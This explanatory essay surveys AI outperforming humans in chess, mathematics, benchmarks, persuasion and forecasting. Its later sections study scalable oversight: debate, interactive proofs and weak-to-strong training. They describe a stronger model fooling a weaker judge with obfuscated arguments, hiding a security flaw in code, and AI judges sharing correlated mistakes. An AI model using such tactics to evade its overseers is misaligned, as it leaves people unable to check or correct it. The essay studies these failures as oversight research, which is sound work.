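Nobody knows yet whether mathematicians will come to understand the Riemann proof, but a chess experiment shows that experts can sometimes learn what a machine has discovered. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that human players did not already have.

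When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that were stronger along the line of play AlphaZero preferred than along the lines it rejected. Each pattern was a possible concept, such as a type of plan or a way of judging a position.

They then removed the patterns that were unlikely to be useful. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept only if this version began to choose the stronger program's moves in new positions of the same kind. To test whether a concept was new, they compared it with the patterns the network produced on games between strong humans and on AlphaZero's own games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games explained it better.

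Four leading grandmasters took part in the last stage. They first chose moves in a set of positions without help, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for those positions without any verbal explanation, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often in the new positions than in the first set. Some of AlphaZero's plans, such as giving up material for an advantage that appears only much later, went against principles that strong players normally follow.

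The result counts against the idea that everything a superhuman machine knows must be beyond human understanding. But the study was very small and had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so part of the improvement may have come from practice or easier positions. It also tested only concepts that a weaker program had learned. The researchers discarded most of the candidate concepts before any human saw them, and people may be unable to learn some of those, or may need a better teacher to do so.

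Mathematicians who study the Riemann proof have one advantage over the grandmasters, because every step of the proof is in the files, while the grandmasters saw AlphaZero's moves but not the reasons for them. But Schut and her colleagues had already picked out a few concepts for the grandmasters and found good examples of each. Nobody has yet done that for the 819,000 theorems and lemmas in Alpöge's code.

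## How far superhuman problem-solving reaches across domains

OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve Navier–Stokes, and Alpöge spent about six weeks with an unreleased model on the Riemann hypothesis. Two results that took so much effort are weak evidence about how often a machine can solve an open problem, and no evidence about fields outside mathematics.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a better grid. In an ordinary grid, each point has four neighbours at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts those 16 neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 8n pairs when the grid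 is large. With numbers that have more such sums, the total grows as

n^(1 + C/log log n),

where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and for decades most mathematicians agreed.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. This value is small, since n^0.014 is only about 25 when n is 10^100, but it disproves the conjecture because it does not shrink as n grows.

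Erdős's grid works because of the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The primes 5 and 13, which multiply to 65, can both be factored in this system, for example 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). These extra factors give 65 its extra sums of squares. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems that have more symmetries and so produce more unit distances. It used established theorems from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist.

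Noga Alon, a mathematician at Princeton, believes that everyone in combinatorial geometry had already thought about the problem. Erdős offered $300 for a solution in 1982 and later $500, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*. Outside mathematicians checked the proof by reading it and wrote a companion paper to explain it. OpenAI says it was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems and had not set it up for this one.

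People could probably have found the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture themselves. The Mathematical Association of America's *AI Solves an 80-Year-Old Erdős Problem* credits the model with assuming that Erdős was wrong and persistently applying known methods until it found a counterexample. Any number theorist who shared that assumption could have used the same tools. Mathematicians also learned something from the result, which they have not yet done from the Riemann proof. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester asked himself whether they now understood the subject better and answered with "a moderated yes".

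OpenAI then published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on long-standing problems. The company first said that nobody had made progress on the main problems for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, so those proofs may owe more to people than the announcement suggested, even if they are correct.

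### Sixty-eight open problems on a fixed budget

Companies can announce their successes without saying how often they failed, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, set up a test that counts failures as well as successes. Bloom, who runs a website listing 1,217 Erdős problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026 (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). He wanted problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal if a person had found it.

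In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and a separate program checks that it has proved the exact statement Epoch gave it.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in the first round. It found a counterexample to one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247, taking about 15 hours on each. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

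Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Over all attempts, it solved five problems:

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

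The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. But a company that reported only the successes could truthfully say that its model had solved a famous problem for $363.

Astra failed on the other 63 problems, but Epoch tried most of them only two to five times. A model with a 25% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt would fail four times in a row about 32% of the time. Having to use Lean also made the test harder. The unit distance proof was 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

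The 3% score soon looked like an underestimate of what AI could do. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, and many of the solutions came in a single release from OpenAI. The other 51 were still open, even though Lean could have checked a solution to any of them.

### What OpenAI released in October

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of results from the model that had solved Navier–Stokes. News reports gave different totals because they counted different things.

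| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| about 4,000 | problems OpenAI gave the model |
| 722 | manuscripts published on 6 October |
| 719 | manuscripts left after OpenAI withdrew three |
| 372 | families of related results |
| 127 | solved problems that came with Lean code at first |

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so there are nearly twice as many manuscripts as families. Reports of more than 300 solved problems refer to the families. Understanding AI counts 706 "significant results" without defining them, but these are probably papers, since the total is close to the number of manuscripts. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* gives 377 results, which looks like a slightly different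 count of families.

According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI claims "solutions to, or significant progress on" hundreds of open problems, so 372 is not the number of problems solved. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but for the same reason this is not a success rate comparable to Epoch's 3%.

OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, who led much of the checking of the Riemann proof, wants OpenAI to publish them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, came up with some of the published questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. If so, nobody else may have tried to answer those questions, so the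 lack of earlier answers is weak evidence that they were hard.

People had certainly tried and failed to solve other problems in the release. One manuscript claims a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

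Another manuscript concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. Over decades, researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and the model's result, if correct, would lower it to 2.25. For n = 1,000,000, lowering the exponent by 0.12 would cut the number of steps to about a fifth, if nothing else changed. But the new method may have so much overhead that it is slower at any size people use, and nobody has yet found a case where it is faster.

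The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. If that is right, most of these results did not need thousands of copies of the agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating the claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

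### How well the October results have held up

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. The company also corrected 14 others. It found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, and a representative said it had published about half the results without full verification. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

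For the rest, people have to read the papers, which is slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found only seven relevant, and that just one had a Lean proof. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

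Lean code does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code probably proves the result anyway. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

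Sutherland expects most of the October results to be correct or repairable, and some to contain serious errors. This seems the most reasonable estimate so far. There were only three withdrawals out of 722, even though many mathematicians would like to find a mistake in OpenAI's work. But most people had read only a small part of the collection.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. The first extends the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a thin needle needs to turn round in, from three dimensions to any number. The second is a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, which says roughly that each added element multiplies the work of solving one standard search problem, as each added switch does for the safe with 50 switches. If the disproof is right, the work grows more slowly than that for large enough problems. OpenAI published both arguments. The third result concerns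 Yang–Mills theory, another Millennium problem. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it, so the result provides little evidence until others can read the proof.

Models other than OpenAI's unreleased one also have the abilities behind these results. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that mathematicians used Meta's Muse Spark, through its ordinary chat window, to help write six papers that solved five open problems. One programmer says that his agents, running on models anyone can use, had solved some of the October problems before OpenAI published them.

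### Why mathematics came first

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can often check the answers, both during training and afterwards. Perhaps AI will surpass people first in fields where answers are easy to check automatically.

Rapid progress in mathematics supports this explanation. Five years ago, an OpenAI model scored 55% on a test of simple word problems, compared with 60% for children aged nine to 12. One reason for the improvement, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, is that answers in mathematics are right or wrong, so models can learn from their mistakes.

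Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a collection of problems that nobody has solved yet, each with a program that can check solutions. One problem is to find a curve with certain rare properties, and its program can test any curve that a person or machine proposes.

Language models fail to factor large numbers even though proposed factors are easy to check, so easy checking is clearly not enough by itself. The final answer doesn't have to be checked automatically either, since people checked the unit distance proof by reading it. The explanation therefore lies in training. A model trained on many problems with automatically checkable answers may become good at related problems that only people can judge.

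ARC-AGI-3 is a harder case for the idea that AI does well where answers are easy to check. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs reasoning tests that people find easy, released this one in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. People can solve every game. Each game automatically checks whether the player has won, yet the best leading model scored only 0.5% at launch. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July.

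On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that gives a model its view of the game and carries out its moves, and 99.9% with another harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working text. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models. The higher score shows what the model can do with better support, which a person who wants a problem solved would use. But people can solve all the games, so even 99.9% shows only that the model is catching up with them.

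These games test how quickly a player learns something unfamiliar. A checker helps a developer who can run millions of practice games much more than it helps a model that has only a few tries at a new game. The low scores in March fit the explanation if checkers help by making long practice possible, but not if having a checker is supposed to be enough.

### Research and biology

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on work where no program can check the result. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers' authors served as the human comparison and also judged the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions turned out much the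 same.

This fits the checker explanation well, because a computer can show whether a program runs but not whether an experiment answers the question. But there are only two cases, and authors may be harsh judges of someone else's different approach to their question. Epoch's 68 problems also came with exact success criteria, while the agents here had to work out for themselves what a good answer would look like.

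Biologists check answers by experiment, which is often slow. The most famous success in the field is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. In 2020 it did far better than the other entrants in a contest that used proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. Measuring one shape can take months or years, but AlphaFold could learn from about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had already measured. A large stock of past answers can substitute for a fast way to check new ones, even if each answer took a long time to obtain.

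New discoveries come without such a stock. Anthropic said on 23 September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. (Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions.) A research group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic claimed only that Claude had helped. But if the Copenhagen group is right, the case is poor evidence that a machine can find what people cannot. To judge Claude's part, we would need to know what the group had already worked out, what it told Claude, and what Claude added that laboratory tests then confirmed.

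### Persuasion

No program can tell whether a message is persuasive by inspecting it, but researchers can measure its effect on people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford compared AI systems with professional canvassers and debate champions. The AI systems were more persuasive than the debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

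The checker explanation can cover persuasion, even though persuasion has no right answer, if we count any quick measurement of success as a checker. Donations, for example, are easy to record, and a company could train a model on such measurements just as it can train one on proofs. The explanation then predicts that AI will do well wherever somebody can measure results quickly and often, including at tasks that have nothing to do with truth.

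Stretching the explanation weakens it, because almost every field has something that people can measure. The evidence is also biased, because we can show that a machine has surpassed people only where we have some way to compare them. If a machine were already better than any historian at explaining the causes of the First World War, it is not clear how anyone would show it. So the demonstrated superhuman abilities would be mostly in fields with reliable ways to check answers, even if machines were improving just as fast elsewhere.

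Superhuman problem-solving in one domain probably does not carry over to all others, since the agents that failed at open-ended research came from the same generation of models that was solving open problems in mathematics. Understanding AI describes a hypothetical world in which AI can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding. METR found much shorter time horizons for visual computer use, which is evidence that ability can be this uneven.

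### Forecasting and the limit of what anyone can know

In some fields, people may already be so close to the best possible performance that a machine cannot pass them by much. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that machines far outplay people at chess, but think that few real tasks leave so much room for improvement. Chance limits accuracy in many other tasks, and they believe skilled people are already near that limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, especially people who work in teams and use simple software. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

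Their argument resembles the one about weather, where tiny unmeasured differences limit every forecaster. A common way to score forecasts, the Brier score, shows how it works. The penalty is

(p − x)²,

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose that, on everything anyone could find out, an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% will have an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and no mind can do better. A forecaster who says 60% will average 0.22. If good human forecasters are usually within ten percentage points of the best possible estimate, a superintelligence could improve their score by only about 0.01.

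An AI system has since finished first among all participants in a season of forecasting on Metaculus, a website where people compete to predict future events. The forecasts were checked against what later happened. The win shows that AI can forecast at least about as well as very good people, and that forecasting doesn't need a kind of judgement that machines lack.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is harder to refute, because it is about the size of the lead. If people really are near the limit, a system could still come first, but only by a tiny margin. A small lead is also hard to tell from luck. In the example above, the forecaster who says 70% beats the one who says 60% by 0.01 on average, but on any single question the better forecaster either wins by 0.07 or loses by 0.13. It would take about 340 independent questions of this kind for the average lead to reach twice its standard error,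 a usual threshold for ruling out chance.

Their case is weaker on questions where the evidence is public but too large for a person to read. People are limited there by time rather than chance, so a machine that reads everything could be well ahead. Nobody knows how many political questions are like this. The persuasion results also count somewhat against them. A system that raises nearly three times as much money as professionals shows that the professionals were far from any limit. But giving to charity is not clearly against the donor's interests, so their prediction about persuasion may still hold.

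Human forecasters have recently struggled to predict AI progress. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI. Alpöge announced the Riemann proof in November. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this alone does not show that the forecasters were wrong. But someone who knew in early November how Alpöge's work with Claude was going would have given a much higher figure, and the forecasters could not have learned that through better reasoning.

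## How large a capability gap each kind of answer requires

When a forecaster lacks the information a question requires, greater ability cannot make up for it, so no capability gap is large enough. On other questions a gap can be enough, and the size required depends mainly on how people will recognise the answer once a machine has found it.

### Winning at chess

Stockfish is rated around 3,600 on the lists that enthusiasts compile from games between chess programs. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, is at about 2,840. The two scales are not strictly comparable, because programs seldom play rated games against people, but 800 points is a reasonable estimate of the gap. By the Elo formula, Carlsen's expected score would be about 1%, equivalent to two draws and 99 losses in 101 games.

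Most people who write chess programs play much worse than Magnus Carlsen. One of the strongest players among them is Vasik Rajlich, an International Master rated about 2,300, who wrote Rybka, the leading program of the late 2000s. A player of his strength would expect to score about one point in 1,800 games against Stockfish, and a club player rated 1,600 would expect one in 100,000. Programmers can still improve a program that plays far better than they do by running thousands of games between the new version and the old one, and keeping a change if the new version scores better. They never have to judge whether a particular move was good, so their own skill doesn't limit how far the program can outplay them.

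The gap a machine needs depends on what people ask of it. It needs a lead of about 800 rating points to win almost every game against the best human, but a much smaller one to show that it is the better player. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64 a game, so the stronger side will almost certainly finish ahead over 100 games.

### Getting through the work in time

If an answer only takes too long to reach, the machine needs speed but no special insight. A 40-year career at 2,000 hours a year is 288 million seconds, so a person who did one round of scrambling a second would need about 3,500 careers to finish a trillion rounds, and colleagues could not help. A machine 3,500 times faster would finish in one career, and one 12 million times faster would finish in a day. An ordinary processor that does a billion rounds a second needs less than 17 minutes.

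### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that the 1939 Jacobian conjecture is false. He had found a counterexample with Claude Fable 5, according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*. The conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to move every point to a new place. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches or shrinks space around each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial rule can undo the first. In a counterexample, the determinant meets this condition, but two different points land in the same place. Anyone given the formulas and the two points can confirm both facts with school algebra, although mathematicians had failed to find such a rule for 87 years.

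For answers like this, a machine can succeed by making more attempts than people do. Suppose 50 specialists each make one serious attempt a month at a problem, and each attempt has one chance in 10,000 of success. They make 600 attempts a year, so success would take them about 17 years on average. A company that runs 10,000 copies of an equally able system at the same pace has a 63% chance of succeeding within a month. The gap is entirely in the number of attempts, which is 200 times as large.

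The machine can even be worse than the specialists. If each of its attempts has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the proof, the company still reaches the same 63% chance of success after ten months. But if the proof needs an idea that the machine would never produce, the company needs a better machine, and no one can work out how much better until one succeeds.

### Questioning a stronger solver

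Some answers are too long or too hard for people to check directly, and no program can check them either. A weak judge may still be able to test a strong solver by asking questions the solver cannot predict. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof.

Take the safe with 50 switches, and suppose a machine claims that exactly 12 of the 2^50 combinations open it. Counting them at a million a second could take 36 years. The judge can instead describe the lock by a polynomial f with one variable for each switch, which equals 1 for a combination that opens the safe and 0 for one that does not. The machine's claim is then that f adds up to 12 over all combinations. The judge proceeds as follows, doing all arithmetic modulo a very large prime p:

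1. She asks the machine to add up f over the other 49 switches while leaving the first variable free. The machine sends back a polynomial s in that one variable.
2. She checks that s(0) + s(1) = 12.
3. She picks a random number r below p, puts it in place of the first variable, and asks the machine to justify the value s(r) in the same way, using the second variable.
4. After 50 rounds, every variable has a number. She calculates f once for those numbers and compares the result with the machine's last claim.

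If the true total is not 12, the machine has to send a false polynomial in the first round, because the true one would fail her check. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the false one will almost always differ from the true one at her random r. That leaves the machine with another false claim in the next round, and so on until she calculates f herself and sees that the last claim is false. If d is 10 and p is about 10^18, the chance that a false total goes undetected through all 50 rounds is at most 50 × 10/10^18, or five in ten million billion.

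Adi Shamir extended this method, which Carsten Lund and colleagues had devised, in *IP = PSPACE* (1992). He proved that a judge with limited time can test the answer to any question that a computer could settle using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, however long the computer took. The solver can be more capable than the judge by any factor, and the judge does not need to trust it.

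The method assumes that somebody can state the question exactly enough to turn it into a polynomial, and that the solver cannot predict the judge's random numbers. The solver also has to calculate all those sums, which may be harder than finding the answer. The judge learns that the claim is true but not why.

### Letting two machines argue

If two machines give different results for the trillion rounds of scrambling, a person can find out which is wrong by asking 40 questions. She first asks both for the number they had after 500 billion rounds. If they agree, they diverged in the second half, and if they disagree, they diverged in the first. Each question halves the number of rounds left to check, so 40 questions reduce a trillion rounds to one. She does that round by hand and sees which machine got it wrong. The method works only if at least one machine is honest and correct, but she doesn't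 need to know which.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using this idea for questions that only experts can answer in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two copies of a system take opposite sides and point out flaws in each other's case. A human picks the winner, which training then rewards. The three proved that if both sides argue as well as possible, a judge with limited time can settle the same wide class of questions as in Shamir's theorem. They also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. A judge program named the digit correctly 59% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 89% of the time when two debaters who could see the whole picture chose the six pixels.

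*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with human judges, who answered questions about a story that only the debating models could read. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. This is encouraging, but the debaters' advantage was access to the text, and they could prove points by quoting it. A judge who had the whole text but couldn't follow it would be in a harder position.

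Debate also assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. This can fail when a dishonest debater presents a 100-step argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and the opponent is sure that the conclusion is false but cannot find the bad step. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a form of debate in which one system breaks the argument into steps and the other states how likely each step is to be true. They proved that the honest side can win without far more computing power than its opponent, provided that tiny changes in those probabilities would not alter the conclusion. Nobody has shown that the arguments people care about meet this condition.

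Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) measured the gap in Elo points in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They rated models in several games between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to fool it, and estimated how often oversight would work if people used a chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger one. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in debates but only 10% of the time when the stronger system hid a security flaw in a program. The success rate fell as the systems grew stronger. These are toy games, and the ratings come from a handful of models, but the results suggest that a 400-point gap, which would be modest in chess, is enough to defeat a judge about half the time or more when the judge has no exact procedure like Shamir's.

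### Training on a weaker teacher's labels

People might also train a strong model with judgements that are often wrong. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with a small model in the place of the human. The small model, about as able as GPT-2 from 2019, answered questions and made many mistakes. The researchers then trained GPT-4 on those answers as if they were correct. They measured success by the share of the gap that GPT-4 recovered:

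(strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model).

If a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels but would have scored 90% with correct labels, the strong model has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 consistently did better than the weaker model whose labels it was trained on. On language tasks, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 when the training also encouraged it to keep its own confident answers. It recovered far less of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

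A student can surpass its teacher in this way only if it already has most of the ability from pre-training, so that the labels only indicate which task to do. The teacher's mistakes must also be hard to copy, because the student can learn a simple error that the teacher makes throughout. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of different language models become more alike as the models grow more capable, so a company that replaces human judges with AI ones may not get independent opinions. Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Yongbin Li got better results by combining the two methods in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), where a weak model produced more useful labels after reading a debate between two strong ones.

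In their experiment, Burns and colleagues had the correct labels, so they could measure how much of the gap GPT-4 had recovered. People who supervise a machine on questions they cannot answer would not have those labels, so they would not know whether it had recovered 80% of the gap or 10%.

### Answers that nobody can check

If no experiment, calculation or expert can check an answer, people cannot tell a superhuman answer from a confident error. Suppose two machines give opposite answers, equally fluent and confident, to the question of whether an octopus feels pain as people do. One of them might reliably get such questions right, but nobody could use its knowledge. A larger capability gap does not help, because a more capable machine is also better at making a wrong answer convincing.

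People could look at the machine's record on questions they can check. If it has answered 300 such questions without a mistake, they can be 95% confident that its error rate on questions of that kind is below about 1%. But the questions nobody can check may be of a different kind, and models do perform differently on different kinds of task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's newest tests, some of which depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although they continued to improve quickly at tasks a program can check.

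For answers that people could never understand, the gap required depends on why they couldn't understand them. If an explanation is ten billion words long, a machine needs to read only about four times as much as a person can in a lifetime. If human concepts are the obstacle, as McGinn believes, no increase in speed or number of copies is certain to be enough. No program could solve the halting problem, however large the gap.

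### From 16 hours to a career

The time horizon offers a way to put a date on one large gap, the point at which an AI system could do by itself a task that would take a person's whole career. In May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, at the upper edge of METR's range, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR described this as at least 16 hours, so it is a lower bound. A career of 80,000 hours is 5,000 times as long, and

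log2(5,000) ≈ 12.3,

so the horizon would have to double 12.3 times.

METR originally estimated the doubling time at seven months. Its January 2026 update gave 89 days for the period since 2024, and later estimates are around four months. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, which would multiply the horizon by 5,000 in 3.7 years. The table shows how long the wait would be at each doubling time from three starting points.

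| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (METR's tasks, May 2026) | 12.3 | 3.0 years | 4.1 years | 7.2 years |
| 100 hours (if the true figure in May was much higher) | 9.6 | 2.4 years | 3.2 years | 5.6 years |
| 2 hours (OpenAI's own research tasks, October 2026) | 15.3 | 3.7 years | 5.1 years | 8.9 years |

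The dates run from late 2028 to 2035. They depend less on the starting point than on the doubling time, because even a sixfold error in the starting point adds or removes fewer than three doublings.

The last row of the table is based on OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports how often agents complete the company's real research tasks without help. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their 50% horizon was therefore somewhere near two hours, far below the figure for METR's tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* explains part of the difference. METR's researchers themselves list ways their original tasks are easier than real work. A program can score every one of them, no other people or agents are involved, and mistakes have consequences in few of them.

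In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data of this kind that forecasts based on METR's chart overestimate both the level of the time horizon and the pace of its growth. He finds that the horizon on OpenAI's tasks at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predict. He has a good case on the level, but OpenAI's own figures support him less on the pace. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they completed more than 23% of tasks twice as long, so at success rates around 23% the horizon more than doubled in seven months.

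The doublings may not be equal steps either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, each doubling added a fairly steady amount of difficulty. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By Fithian's analysis, the doublings up to o1 were mostly easy, and they took about six months each. The later doublings were harder but took only three to four months each, which makes recent progress look more impressive.

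These figures are very uncertain. Lee notes that METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's November update added much longer tasks, but nobody has timed people on a task that takes 40 years. The calculation therefore extends the trend thousands of times beyond the point where anyone has measured it reliably.

Even forecasters who know the measure well have found it hard to predict a year ahead. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that in January she guessed the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under about 15. By March this already felt much too conservative to her, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours within weeks. Progress could slow down or speed up. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a slowdown once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. But METR's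 investigation of Anthropic found that the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

### Why the proofs came sooner

Even the most optimistic row of the table gave no reason to expect proofs of the Navier–Stokes blowup and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Many mathematicians had spent much of their careers on these problems without solving them. Part of the explanation is that METR tests public models, while OpenAI and Alpöge used internal ones, which may have had longer horizons. But longer horizons alone would explain the proofs only if a model's horizon had doubled 12 more times, and the horizon is also a poor guide to problems of this kind.

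It sets the bar at a 50% chance on a single attempt, but with a checker a much lower chance is enough. OpenAI's figures from March give a rough idea of how much difference this makes. The agents succeeded on 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks (odds of about 0.30) and on 13% of the four-to-eight-hour ones (odds of about 0.15), so doubling the length halved the odds. If that pattern held for all lengths, a system with a horizon of H hours would complete a task of L hours with probability

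H/(H + L).

For H = 16 and L = 80,000, the chance of success is one in 5,001. With 10,000 independent attempts, a company would have an 86% chance of at least one success, and with about 15,000 it would have a 95% chance. So a machine that is 12 doublings short of reliably doing a career's work might already do it once in a few thousand tries, and one success is enough if the company can run 10,000 copies and check the results.

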